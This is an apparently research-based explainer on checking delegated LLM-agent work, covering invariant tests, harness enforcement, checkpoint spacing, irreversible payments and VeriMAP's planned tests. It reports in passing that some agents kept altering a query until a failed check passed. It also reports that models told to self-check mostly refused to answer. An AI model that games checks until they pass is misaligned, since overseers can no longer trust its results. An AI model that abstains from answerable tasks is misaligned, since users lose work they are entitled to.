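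The verifier could find this mistake only because the tool had to return the marked image and a log as well as the number. Liu and colleagues analysed 1,229 runs from three benchmarks and found this kind of error, where a tool runs normally but returns a wrong result, in 22.7 to 41.3 percent of the tasks that relied on tools, depending on the benchmark. The error reached the final answer in at least 82.0 percent of the affected tasks. Checking the evidence, together with records of how each tool had performed on similar tasks, reduced that share by 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points.

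An *invariant* is a property that must hold whenever a service works correctly. It can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. For a count with a filter, the records that meet a condition and the records that don't must add up to all the records:

N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F)

Here N is the count the service returns, C is the condition to be tested, and F is any other conditions in the query.

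Suppose 240 records in the catalog passed quality control, and 90 of these are tumor samples. The agent queries the service for the number of records that meet both conditions. The harness then sends two more queries, one for the number of records that passed quality control and one for the number that passed but are not tumor samples. A working service returns 90, 240 and 150, and 90 + 150 = 240. A service that ignores sample type returns 240 every time. Since 240 + 240 is not 240, the check fails, which shows that the service did not answer the question. The harness repeats the test for each condition, so a query with three conditions needs six extra queries.

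The test can give a false pass if the service makes the same mistake in both counts. Suppose it treats 20 "tumor-adjacent" samples as tumor samples because the names begin the same way. It then returns 110 for tumor samples and 130 for the rest, which still add up to 240. The test can also give a false alarm if, for example, ten records have no sample type. The service may leave them out of both counts, so the sum will fall short of the total even though both counts are right.

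Other operations have their own invariants, such as that every record in a filtered list must meet the filter, or that a request must use only parameters listed in the service's documentation. An agent can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes. When the researchers sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research services, ten ignored at least one. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225. Changing the filter's value exposed 26 of the 28 names that the services ignored.

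Exact tests of this kind were available for 61 of 84 operations in 13 well-documented services. They covered all 43 operations that search or list records, but only 5 of the 16 that look up a single record. For operations that change something, such as updating the bank details, the paper proposes the invariant that reading the record afterwards must return what the agent wrote, but does not test it.

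To check the supplier payment by reading the changed state directly, the delegator should find the record from the original request. If the second agent changed the wrong record, an identifier from its report could lead the delegator to that same record. The delegator should also read from the system that will make the payment, because a tool's reply to an update may only repeat the values in the request. Even then, the record can only show that the update matches the request. To find out whether the supplier's letter contained a wrong number, the delegator would have to contact the supplier.

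### Warning the model or withholding the result

A check can find a failure and still not prevent the harm, because the agent may carry on anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compared several responses to a count that failed the invariant test, using the same seven models and the same faults:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, mean | Lowest and highest model |
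|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% and 87% |
| The harness warns the model | 70.1% | 19% and 87% |
| The harness warns the model, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% |
| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% |

The warnings affected the models' answers, but the models usually still reported the count. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without faults to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

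The results were similar when the judge received the output of the extra queries. It flagged 82.4 percent of the faulty runs, but 71.2 percent of answers were still wrong when it could only advise. When the harness enforced its verdict, the share of wrong answers fell to 6.1 percent. Reliable protection therefore needed both evidence of the failure and a harness that acted on it.

When a count fails, the harness repeats the call once. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number and tells the agent that the result is unverified. The harness accepts an answer only if the count comes from a query that passed, and after rejecting two answers it reports that the count cannot be determined. Removing the number matters: in a version that left the failed count visible, as many as 24.8 percent of a model's answers were wrong, partly because agents kept changing the query until one passed.

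Withholding results mostly made agents abstain. In faulty runs, correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent, and agents responded "unknown" 95.8 percent of the time. In runs without faults, accuracy stayed at 84.9 percent. If a quarter of runs were faulty, agents with this protection would answer 67 percent of the tasks and get 3.3 percent of those wrong. Without it, they would answer 90 percent and get 24.6 percent of those wrong.

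Agents can recover from an error if the check also shows them what to change. In an experiment on nine public services, agents received documentation with one wrong filter name. With checks in place, wrong answers fell from 89.8 to 21.3 percent, and correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. The gain came from the check that rejects unlisted parameters, which stops the faulty call before it runs and often points the agent to the right name.

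Newer models also needed the protection. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in an average of 70.2 percent of faulty runs without it and 0.5 percent with it. When the researchers instead told the models to run the invariant test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 percent, but accuracy in runs without faults dropped from 92.1 to 20.4 percent. The paper suggests that the models mostly refused to answer. These results are a good reason to have ordinary code run such a test.

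The 1.7 percent applies only to the six types of fault that the invariant could expose. On six new types, wrong answers fell from 61.1 to 24.5 percent when the harness ran without a model. Another harness calculated a replacement count in a different way, and on the new faults it marked 49 wrong replacements as verified. A delegator should therefore treat an automatic repair as new work that needs its own check.

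### Repeating a check

If one imperfect check leaves too much doubt, the delegator can run another and accept the work only if both pass. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give an exact formula for how much this helps. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let ε be the probability that the work is wrong before any check and q the probability that it is wrong after passing *t* checks. Then

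q / (1 − q) = ε / (1 − ε) × (false-pass rate / true-pass rate)ᵗ

The true-pass rate is the share of good work that the check accepts. Each pass multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by the same ratio.

The imperfect check in the supplier example accepts 30 percent of failed updates and 90 percent of good ones, so the ratio is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. If an update has a 20 percent chance of having failed, its odds of failure before the check are 0.25.

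| Checks passed | Odds that the update is wrong | Probability that it is wrong | Good updates that pass every check | Average attempts per accepted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 20% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.7% | 90% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 2.7% | 81% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 73% | 1.70 |

The last column assumes the delegator replaces each rejected update with a new, independent attempt. Each extra check makes the accepted work more reliable but also rejects more good work, which someone has to redo.

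A second check may be useless if the delegator can't ask for a new attempt. Out of 100 updates, 72 good ones and 6 failed ones pass the first check. The second check would reject about 7 of those good ones and 4 of the failed ones, so an update that passed the first check and failed the second would probably still be good. If the delegator gains as much by paying for a good update as it loses by paying for a failed one, it should pay regardless of the second check's result.

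Repeating a check makes accepted work more reliable only if the check passes failed work less often than good work. If it passes 90 percent of both, then no number of passes changes the odds that the work is good. If it never passes failed work, one pass is enough.

The formula also assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently of each other, both on good work and on bad work, but often they don't. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the same 78 updates pass both, and 6 of the 78 have failed, so the probability of an error stays at 7.7 percent however many times the delegator repeats the check.

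A second check can make accepted work less reliable. Suppose it passes every failed update that the first check passed, but wrongly rejects different good ones from the first. The 6 failed updates still pass both checks, but only about 65 good ones do, so the probability that an accepted update is wrong rises to 8.5 percent.

### When attempts and checks share their errors

Attempts by the same model often go wrong together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If each attempt were independently right 60 percent of the time, and all the wrong ones gave the same value, ten matching answers would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

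In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each task in a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34 percent of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74 percent of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47 percent. A majority vote would therefore have discarded many correct answers, and could not have corrected any error that all ten attempts shared.

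Their remedy is to have the same model check the attempts against the source files, with separate procedures for disputed and unanimous claims. In their example, the task asks for a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft and a third takes 120 million from the final report, but all three give the currency as dollars. The model can settle the amount by checking the file's version history. Because the attempts agree on the currency, the model has to question it unprompted and look up the source's metadata to discover that it should be euros.

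Checking disputed claims brought most of the benefit. When the checks were used only to choose among the ten existing attempts, the chosen attempt beat the average of the ten by 6.1 points where the attempts disagreed and by 0.6 points where they agreed. This is partly because choosing cannot help much when all the answers are the same. But the model also often checked the wrong step. In about 70 percent of the shared errors it failed to correct, it had checked an intermediate result that was right, while the mistake was in a later step.

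Zhang and colleagues also let the model write its own checking instructions after seeing where it had failed on other tasks. On both benchmarks where they tried this, the model included a warning not to treat a recalculation that matches the existing answers as confirmation. The warning is sensible because a model that repeats a calculation from the same mistaken starting point will get the same wrong result.

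Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a general limit on what extra agents can contribute. Let E be all the evidence that enters a system of agents from outside, including the results of any tools, and let Y be the correct answer. The agents may divide up the work, criticise one another and pass messages in any pattern without loops before the system takes an action A. Then

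average loss from A ≥ V(E)

where V(E) is the lowest average loss that a single ideal decision maker could achieve with the same evidence. The proof is short. Once you know E, nothing the agents write or choose at random carries further information about Y. The system therefore amounts to a rule that, for given evidence, picks each possible action with some probability. The average loss from such a mixture cannot be lower than the loss from the best action in it, and an ideal decision maker would always take the best one.

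A panel of reviewers who all read the same report therefore cannot do better than one ideal reader of it. Testing the program by running it, or checking the supplier's record, adds to E and can lower the limit itself.

A second reading can still help despite the theorem, because real models are not ideal decision makers and a reviewer may catch a slip in the first model's reasoning. *VeriHarness* gives some idea of how much it helps. A single attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.6 on average across five benchmarks. Having the same model judge ten attempts and pick the best raised the score to 50.6. Giving the judge source files and tools raised it to 51.6, and adding checking procedures and instructions raised it to 53.7. So access to evidence helped, and guidance on what to look for helped further.

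Ao and colleagues tested how much new evidence helps the small model GPT-4.1 mini. On questions about fictional entities, which it could not have learned about in training, a lookup tool raised its accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 percent. On 200 general-knowledge questions, access to Wikipedia did not improve its accuracy, which was 90.7 percent without it and 87.2 percent with it.

In another experiment, the general-knowledge questions were passed along a chain of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 43.5 percent with three agents and 22.5 percent with five, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Since the later agents never saw the original question, this measures the information lost in the messages, not the value of a reviewer. But a delegator can cause the same loss by giving a reviewer only the delegate's summary,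 so it should also pass on the original request and the evidence.

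## Spacing checks in a long chain of steps

The delegator in the supplier example has only one update to check. An agent that delegates sixteen steps in a row, each building on the last, also has to decide how often to check. If it checks after every step, most of the checks will find nothing, but if it waits until the end, one early mistake can force it to redo everything.

Supercomputer engineers have the same problem, because a machine with enough parts fails often. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2013) considers a machine with 100,000 components, each of which fails on average once in 100 years. Such a machine fails about every 8.8 hours, so a ten-day calculation has almost no chance of finishing without a failure. To avoid starting over, the program saves its state at intervals, in *checkpoints*.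 After a failure, it goes back to a checkpoint and repeats the work it has done since, which engineers call rollback.

Some of these failures are obvious, such as crashes, but others silently corrupt data. For example, two bits flip in memory, the program keeps running, and the error shows up only when the program uses the corrupted data.

### Young's rule and the version for silent errors

Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, μ the average time between failures, and T the time from one checkpoint to the next. The program spends a share C/T of its time on saving. A crash comes, on average, halfway through an interval and wastes T/2 of work. Since there is one crash every μ, the share of time lost to crashes is T/(2μ). The total waste is roughly

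C/T + T/(2μ)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2Cμ)

This rule comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). Engineers have used it for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). If saving takes ten minutes on the machine above, the best interval is √(2 × 10 × 526), or about 103 minutes.

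To find a silent error, the program has to run a check, which takes time V, just before it saves. An error anywhere in the interval stays hidden until that check, so the program must repeat the whole interval and not just half of it. The waste is now (V + C)/T + T/μ, and the best interval is

T = √((V + C)μ)

The factor 2 disappears because each error now wastes T instead of T/2. If checking and saving together take ten minutes, the best interval falls to about 72 minutes.

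A program can also check several times between saves, dividing the interval into *m* equal segments and checking after each. An error in the first segment wastes one segment and an error in the last wastes all *m*, so the average loss is (m + 1)/2 segments. As the number of checks grows, this loss falls from the whole interval with one check toward half the interval, which is the average loss from a crash. Aupy and colleagues' expressions imply that the best number of checks per save is roughly √(C/V). A program that takes 600 seconds to save (C) and 20 seconds to check (V) should check five or six times per save.

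Software agents can often copy a file quickly but need longer to check its contents. Aupy and colleagues find that saving more often than checking helps only when saves take much less time than checks. With 6-second saves and 100-second checks, the best pattern was three saves per check. When a check fails, the program works back through the unchecked saves until it finds a good one.

### Errors that surface late

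Sometimes the program runs no check and an error simply surfaces after a delay. It seems natural that slower detection should change the best interval, and an earlier paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien gave a formula in which it did. Aupy and colleagues show that the formula is wrong. If the times between errors and the delays both follow exponential distributions, the expected time to complete an amount of work *w* and save it is

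exp(R/μ) × (D + μ + δ) × (exp((w + C)/μ) − 1)

where R is the time needed to restore a checkpoint, D is the downtime after an error is found, and δ is the average delay before detection. The delay appears only in the second factor and the spacing only in the third. A longer delay therefore makes every spacing more expensive in the same proportion, and the best one stays the same. In effect, the delay is extra downtime that the program pays for once per error.

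This result assumes that the program keeps every checkpoint and can identify the good ones. Any checkpoint saved between an error and its discovery contains the error. If the program keeps only the last few, all of them may be corrupted, in which case it has to start again from the beginning.

Aupy and colleagues calculate this risk for a ten-day run on the machine above, assuming that the program keeps three checkpoints and that errors take about 18 minutes on average to surface. The risk of losing the whole run is about 1 in 2,600 if each save takes ten minutes, and about 1 in 2 if each takes one minute. Faster saves raise the risk because Young's rule puts the checkpoints closer together, so the last three cover much less time. Lowering the risk to 1 in 10,000 requires spacing the saves more than three times as far apart, which raises the waste from under 10 percent to 15 percent.

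Checking immediately before every save removes the risk of saving a corrupted checkpoint, as long as the check is reliable. The same applies to an agent's notes, because restarting from a summary written after an unnoticed failure brings the failure back.

### The law for language-model agents

Zhao and colleagues derive a version of the rule for language-model agents, measured in model calls instead of hours. A chain has *n* steps, each of which takes one call. Given a correct starting point, each step goes wrong with probability *e*. After every *k* steps, the agent runs a check that takes *c* calls. If the check fails, the agent discards those *k* steps and repeats them from the last checkpoint.

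One attempt at a segment costs k + c. It succeeds only if all *k* steps are right, which has probability (1 − e)ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/(1 − e)ᵏ attempts on average. There are n/k segments, and the expected cost of the chain is therefore

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)⁻ᵏ

To find the best *k*, let β = −ln(1 − e), which is close to *e* when errors are rare. The logarithm of the cost per step is ln(1 + c/k) + βk. Setting its derivative to zero gives k² + ck = c/β, and the positive solution is

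k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

When both *e* and *ce* are small, this is close to √(c/e). This matches the silent-error rule, because 1/e is the average number of steps between errors.

With e = 0.049, the best interval is about 4 steps if a check costs as much as one step, 7 if it costs as much as four steps, and 12 if it costs as much as sixteen. For a chain of 16 steps, the formula gives these expected costs for the intervals that divide the chain evenly:

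| Price of a check | Every step | Every 2 steps | Every 4 | Every 8 | At the end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 27 | 24 | 27 | 38 |
| 4 | 84 | 53 | 39 | 36 | 45 |
| 16 | 286 | 159 | 98 | 72 | 71 |

Checking every 12 steps in a chain of 16 leaves a segment of four steps that needs its own check. The total comes to 76, so checking only at the end is slightly better.

A delegator does not need to know *e* exactly, because the total work changes slowly near the best interval. Suppose a check takes as much work as one step, and the delegator checks every four steps because it believes *e* is 0.049. If *e* is actually 0.10, the best interval is three steps, but checking every four takes only about 4 percent more work.

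### The GPT-6 Astra experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the law with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic. At each step the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add another, and keep the last 16 digits. They measured an error rate of 0.049 per step on separate data. At that rate, 44.8 percent of chains without checks should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did.

Each check was ordinary code that tested whether a segment had ended on the right number. The researchers counted a check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and the best intervals among those tested were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. For checks that counted as one step and ran every four steps, they predicted 24.4 steps of work and measured 24.2. The prediction was less accurate for chains checked only at the end, which needed 2.08 attempts on average instead of the predicted 2.23.

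Another test compared strategies on new chains and required a failure rate of 10 percent or less. The strategies included running without checks, checking each step, voting among repeated attempts (which needs no check), and rollback. A rule fixed in advance chose rollback with a check every four steps. That strategy failed on 1 of 100 chains and used the least work of those that met the limit. It averaged the equivalent of 25.2 steps, exactly as forecast, although the simple formula gives 23.8 when each check counts as 0.874 of a step. No chain should fail with a perfect check and unlimited retries, so for the failed chain the check was imperfect, retries were limited, or both.

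This is good evidence that the law works for choosing an interval when a reliable check is available, but it doesn't show that agents usually have such a check. The code combined a whole segment's constants into a single formula and calculated where the segment should end, so it could have done the entire task without the model, and a delegator that could do this would have no reason to delegate.

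### When errors are not independent

The law assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. They prove that the law still gives limits on the average total work if the delegator knows a range for the error rate that holds at every step and after every rollback. For example, suppose the rate is always between 2 and 10 percent and a check takes as much work as one step. A 16-step chain checked every four steps then takes, on average, the work of between 21.7 and 30.5 steps, including checks and repeated steps. The average error rate alone is not enough to set such limits.

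If some steps are known to be riskier than others, even spacing is no longer best. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models a person supervising an agent, finds uneven spacings by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. The same method works for rollback. Let F(i) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from a verified state *i*, and T(i, j) the expected cost of getting from there to a verified state *j*, including retries. Then

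F(i) = the smallest value of T(i, j) + F(j) over all later states j

In an example with five states, the best plan was to check at states 2, 3 and 5. The model also includes a form of recovery that takes less effort than full rollback. After a failed check, the person looks through the steps one by one for the first mistake and corrects it, and the agent redoes only the steps after it.

Errors that repeat are more serious. The law treats each retry as a fresh attempt, but if a misunderstood request causes the same mistake every time, the agent never gets past the segment. A delegator therefore needs to limit retries and change the request between them.

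The agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores an earlier state but keeps its notes on what went wrong. It first picks a range of checkpoints from before the decision that committed it to the failing course. It then chooses one of them, excluding known dead ends and considering how often it has already returned to each.

### When the check is imperfect or reads every step

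If a check gives a false pass, the agent saves a corrupted checkpoint and builds every later segment on it. The imperfect check from the supplier example passes 30 percent of failed work and rejects 10 percent of good work. Suppose the agent uses it every four steps on the 16-step chain, with e = 0.049. About 82 percent of attempts at a segment are correct, so 74 percent are correct and pass (0.82 × 0.9), and 5.5 percent are wrong and pass (0.18 × 0.3). About 6.9 percent of accepted segments are therefore wrong, and a quarter of chains contain at least one wrong segment. That is better than the 55 percent failure rate without checks, but much worse than the zero failure rate given by the law. Repeating the check helps to the extent that its mistakes are independent, as explained earlier.

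A cheap imperfect check can also work well alongside an expensive reliable one. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a 5 percent error rate, a perfect check costing 2, and a weaker check costing 0.2 that passes 1 percent of wrong steps and rejects 5 percent of good ones:

| Policy | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Perfect check about every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two weak checks after every step, no rollback | 1.63 |
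| One weak check after every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The weak check catches almost every error immediately, so the agent rarely has to repeat a long segment. The perfect check then removes the few errors the weak check misses.

The law also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however long the segment is. This is true of a check on the final state alone, but not of one that covers the record of every step. If the work of a check is purely proportional to the number of steps, the agent should check after every step, because waiting saves no checking work and means redoing more steps after an error. If a check takes a fixed amount of work *v* plus *h* for each step, the formula for the best *k* still works with c replaced by v/(1 + h). For instance, if v is 4 and h is 1, the best interval at e = 0.049 falls from 7 steps to 5.

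Checking only the final state can miss damage an agent does along the way, such as changing the name on an account and never changing it back. In the arithmetic chains, by contrast, a wrong number stays wrong to the end, so a final check can detect it.

### Steps the agent cannot undo

An agent cannot always roll back to an earlier state. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the harness can always reset what the agent knows by cutting text from the model's input, but it can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world. The paper calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the compensation would cost too much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some form of rollback in only 27 and reports that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

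The delegator should therefore check the preceding work before any irreversible step, whatever the regular spacing. Suppose step 7 of the 16-step chain is a payment and the agent checks every four steps. Steps 5 and 6 will be unchecked when it makes the payment, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.951², or 9.6 percent. If a perfect check costs as much as one step, running it before the payment is worthwhile whenever an error would cause a loss of more than about 10 times that cost.

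Moving the checks adds very little work. If the agent checks after steps 3 and 6 instead of after step 4, the first six steps take 9.3 units of work on average, compared with 9.2 at the ideal spacing of four steps.

The agent also needs a checkpoint immediately after the payment. Without one, an error in step 8 would make the agent roll back to a state from before the payment and pay again. If the payment goes wrong, a check can help the agent limit the damage, but rollback can't recover the money.

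Some systems enforce a stop of this kind in code. *MemTX* (2026) divides an agent's tools into reversible and irreversible ones and gates the irreversible ones. In its running example, the agent cannot issue a refund while its belief that the customer is eligible is tentative. It must first commit that belief or drop it. The gate lets reversible actions through, so the agent can keep working in the meantime.

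*Cordon* (2026) postpones outside effects. The agent makes its local changes in a form that the system can discard, and the system holds back effects such as outgoing messages until it has validated the whole batch against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the relevant policy. If validation fails, the system never sends the messages. Once it has sent them, it can only audit them or try to compensate for them. Postponing an action works only when no later step in the batch needs its result. If the agent needs the supplier's receipt to continue, it has to make the payment partway through the batch, so it has to check before paying.

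### Plans that branch

In a chain where any error ruins the final result, a mistake at step 3 does as much harm as one at step 13. Many real plans are less fragile. They split into parallel branches that rejoin, and later steps sometimes correct earlier ones. In such plans, the delegator has to decide where to check as well as how often.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an error at each step affects the final answer. They first ran a workflow normally, with the model's random variation turned off. Then they put a fault into one step, reran everything after it, and recorded how much the final answer's accuracy changed. They used three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. About 29 percent altered the step's instructions, 19 percent removed some of the information it should have received, and 53 percent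 replaced its output with a faulty one. A step's vulnerability is the average change over all the faults.

Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, errors in the last step did the most harm, because no later step can correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most harmful, since misreading the task can affect every step that follows. Errors in the middle did the least harm, except in steps that combine several inputs. The number of later steps that used a result made little or no difference to how much harm an error in it did.

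Their rule for a limited budget is therefore to check the last step, then the first, and then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they have. With the same budget, this gave more accurate final answers than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

Checking also takes time. Ro and colleagues found that a single model-based check could take up to 28.9 times as long as the work it checked. Sherlock therefore starts the next steps while the check is running, and discards them if the check changes the result they used. If the check leaves the result unchanged with probability *m*, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the work in the steps already started. With *m* = 0.8 and three steps of 10 units each, the expected waste is 6 units.

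Later work may still be usable after an earlier result changes, because the new version may differ only in wording. For tasks in ordinary language, Sherlock measures how much the two versions overlap and keeps the later work if they are close enough. For code and mathematics, this measure was no better than chance at telling whether two answers were equivalent, so Sherlock discards the later work whenever the result changes.

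On three benchmarks, Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 percent compared with no checks. Its checks cost 26.0 percent less than those of a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Running ahead reduced the average time to a verified answer by 22 to 49 percent, depending on the benchmark. The main model in these tests was Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model. A stronger model might correct more of its own errors mid-plan, or make them in different places.

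A delegator also needs more than the vulnerability scores to place its checks. The scores measure how much harm an error would do, not how likely the error is. A last step that almost never fails may need a check less than a middle step that fails one time in three. The scores also count only harm to the final answer. A payment in the middle of a workflow could go to the wrong account and leave the final answer correct, so its score would be low. The payment would still need a check before it is made, and the agent should not start later steps until that check is finished.

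## Whether to write checks into the plan

A delegator that knows which check to use, and how often, still has to decide whether to make it part of the plan. It can write the check in as a step, leave it to a program that monitors the work from outside, decide during the work whether to check, or do without checks. Planning researchers had tried all four approaches by the end of the 1990s.

Draper and colleagues' widget plan has the check written in, as the inspection step that decides whether the robot ships or rejects the widget.

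*Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans* (Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi, 1986) describes a separate program that adds checks to a robot's finished plan. The program inserts requests for sensor readings and predicts the readings that each action should produce. If the actual readings match the predictions, the robot can treat the action as done.

In *Cost-Effective Sensing during Plan Execution* (1994), Hansen let the agent adjust its checks as it worked. Because each check takes time or resources, the interval before the next one depended on the state the agent had just seen, and the agent could check more often when necessary.

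The conformant plans of Smith and Weld do without checks altogether.

Today's agents combine these approaches. For example, AMV-Guard chooses its checks during the work, while the harness in the catalog experiments runs fixed tests from outside. The dispute is mostly over whether the plan should also contain checks.

### What a delegator gains by writing a check down

Once the check is in the plan, the delegator subtracts the effort of checking from that plan's value before comparing it with others. With a perfect check that takes effort *k*, delegating the bank update is worth 51 − *k*. Doing the update itself is worth 46.5, so the delegator should do that if *k* is more than 4.5. A delegator that compares the two plans first and thinks of the check afterwards will delegate even then, and lose *k* by checking.

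A check also needs time and access. The delegator may need permission to read the payment system, and it has to read the record before the invoice is due. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey of agents that do office and technical work, points out that verification can happen during the work or after it. Only a check during the work can stop a wrong payment.

Some evidence is lost if nobody requests it in advance, just as a widget's blemishes can't be seen once it has been painted. A delegate that returns only a final number may no longer have the log or marked image that a verifier needs, so the delegating agent has to ask for them in the original request.

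Writing checks into the plan also lets people inspect them. Before any money moves, a person who reads the plan can see that the payment follows an update nobody will check. Afterwards, anyone can compare the plan with the record of tool calls to see whether a planned check took place. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built language-model judges that look for mistakes in the records of agents' runs, including one for whether an agent kept to its plan. They could not use that judge on two of the three agents they studied, because those agents' records contained no explicit plan.

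### Delegating only what can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a subtask only if its result can be checked precisely, an approach they call contract-first decomposition. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the subtask until each piece can be verified with an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

Suppose a delegator wants another agent to find the best supplier of a part but has no test for "best". It can instead ask for every supplier that offers the part below a certain price, with a link to each offer, and then for the delivery time each supplier states. A program can check both answers against the suppliers' pages. The delegator itself then weighs price against delivery time.

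With contract-first decomposition, every subtask can pass its check while the whole task fails. If a delegator splits an archive search by folder and forgets one folder, each agent can prove that it searched its own part, but the contract they were looking for may be in the forgotten folder. The split therefore needs a check too. Tomašev and colleagues propose the method as part of a general framework and do not test it.

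### How VeriMAP attaches tests to subtasks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests VeriMAP, a system based on a similar idea. A strong language model splits a task into subtasks, fixes the name and format of everything passed between them, and writes the tests that each result must pass. Some tests are short Python programs that check the result's type, format or correctness. Others are ordinary-language instructions that another model applies.

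A cheaper model then carries out each subtask without access to the overall task. If the result fails any test, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If every attempt fails, the planner uses the record of what happened to write a new plan, and the work starts over. The system stops trying after five rounds.

Xu and colleagues compared this with a similar system that had no checks, and with one that had generic checks, in which a model with access to tools judged each result against the subtask's instructions. In all three, GPT-4.1 did the planning and GPT-4o mini did the subtasks. They also gave whole tasks to GPT-4.1 alone, with the same tools. The benchmarks cover questions that require several searches (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard) and mathematics (GSM8K and Olympiads). The figures are the percentage of tasks each system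 got right:

| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan without checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan with generic checks | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| Generic checks, no new plans | 73.2 | 86.5 | 28.4 | 82.0 | 23.6 |
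| VeriMAP, no new plans | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

On every benchmark, delegating without checks did worse than not delegating. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 91.8 to 57.2 percent. Much of the improvement from adding checks only made up for this loss. VeriMAP beat GPT-4.1 alone by only 0.4 points on Olympiads (two problems out of 500) and by three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard, but by 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG.

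The comparison with generic checks is more informative about writing checks into the plan. VeriMAP was about 12 points better on both Olympiads and BigCodeBench-Hard, though the difference on BigCodeBench-Hard is only nine tasks. It was hardly better on MultiHopRAG.

One Olympiads problem shows how a planned check can help. The task was to find a value of x that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another unknown, a. Both systems rearranged the equation to give a as a fraction and found that its denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2. But at −2 the numerator is also zero, so −2 always solves the equation and only 2 is a correct answer. The generic check received only the result of the previous step and accepted −2. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the last step and written a Python test for that step. The test rejected −2, and the next attempt was right.

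The planner had thus made sure the step had the evidence it needed. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because some of VeriMAP's advantage may come from better plans rather than from the tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that having to write tests improves planning.

The last two rows of the table show how much the response to a failed check matters. Without new plans, VeriMAP lost about 9 points on both Olympiads and BigCodeBench-Hard and fell below GPT-4.1 alone. New plans helped less with generic checks, and not at all on BigCodeBench-Hard. A specific test seems to give the planner more useful information for writing a new plan. A check is worth nothing if it cannot change the next action, so a delegator that writes a check into its plan also has to write what to do with the result.

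Other planners gave mixed results. With the reasoning model o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4 percent of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6 percent for o3 alone and 56.9 percent for generic checks. On MultiHopRAG, however, it did worse than generic checks with both o3 (55.8 against 65.8 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4 (64.6 against 79.0 percent). With Claude, it also did worse than a plan with no checks (74.2 percent). Nearly all the tests on MultiHopRAG were instructions in ordinary language, while most of those for code and mathematics were programs.

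### When the test repeats the planner's mistake

If the same model writes the instructions and the test, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose the planner misreads the supplier's letter as being about the wrong subsidiary. It will tell the second agent to update that subsidiary's record, and then test whether that record has changed. The second agent does what it was told, the test passes, and the payment goes to the wrong place.

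VeriMAP's results suggest that many mistakes get through its tests. On Olympiads, it gave wrong answers on 58.8 percent of tasks, and on 55.4 percent of all tasks the wrong answer had passed. This is partly because the system keeps trying until an answer passes, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the tests cannot detect. An answer that passed was right about 42 percent of the time, allowing for the few correct answers that the tests rejected. The figure for generic checks was about 30 percent, so a pass from VeriMAP was better evidence that an answer was right, though still not good evidence.

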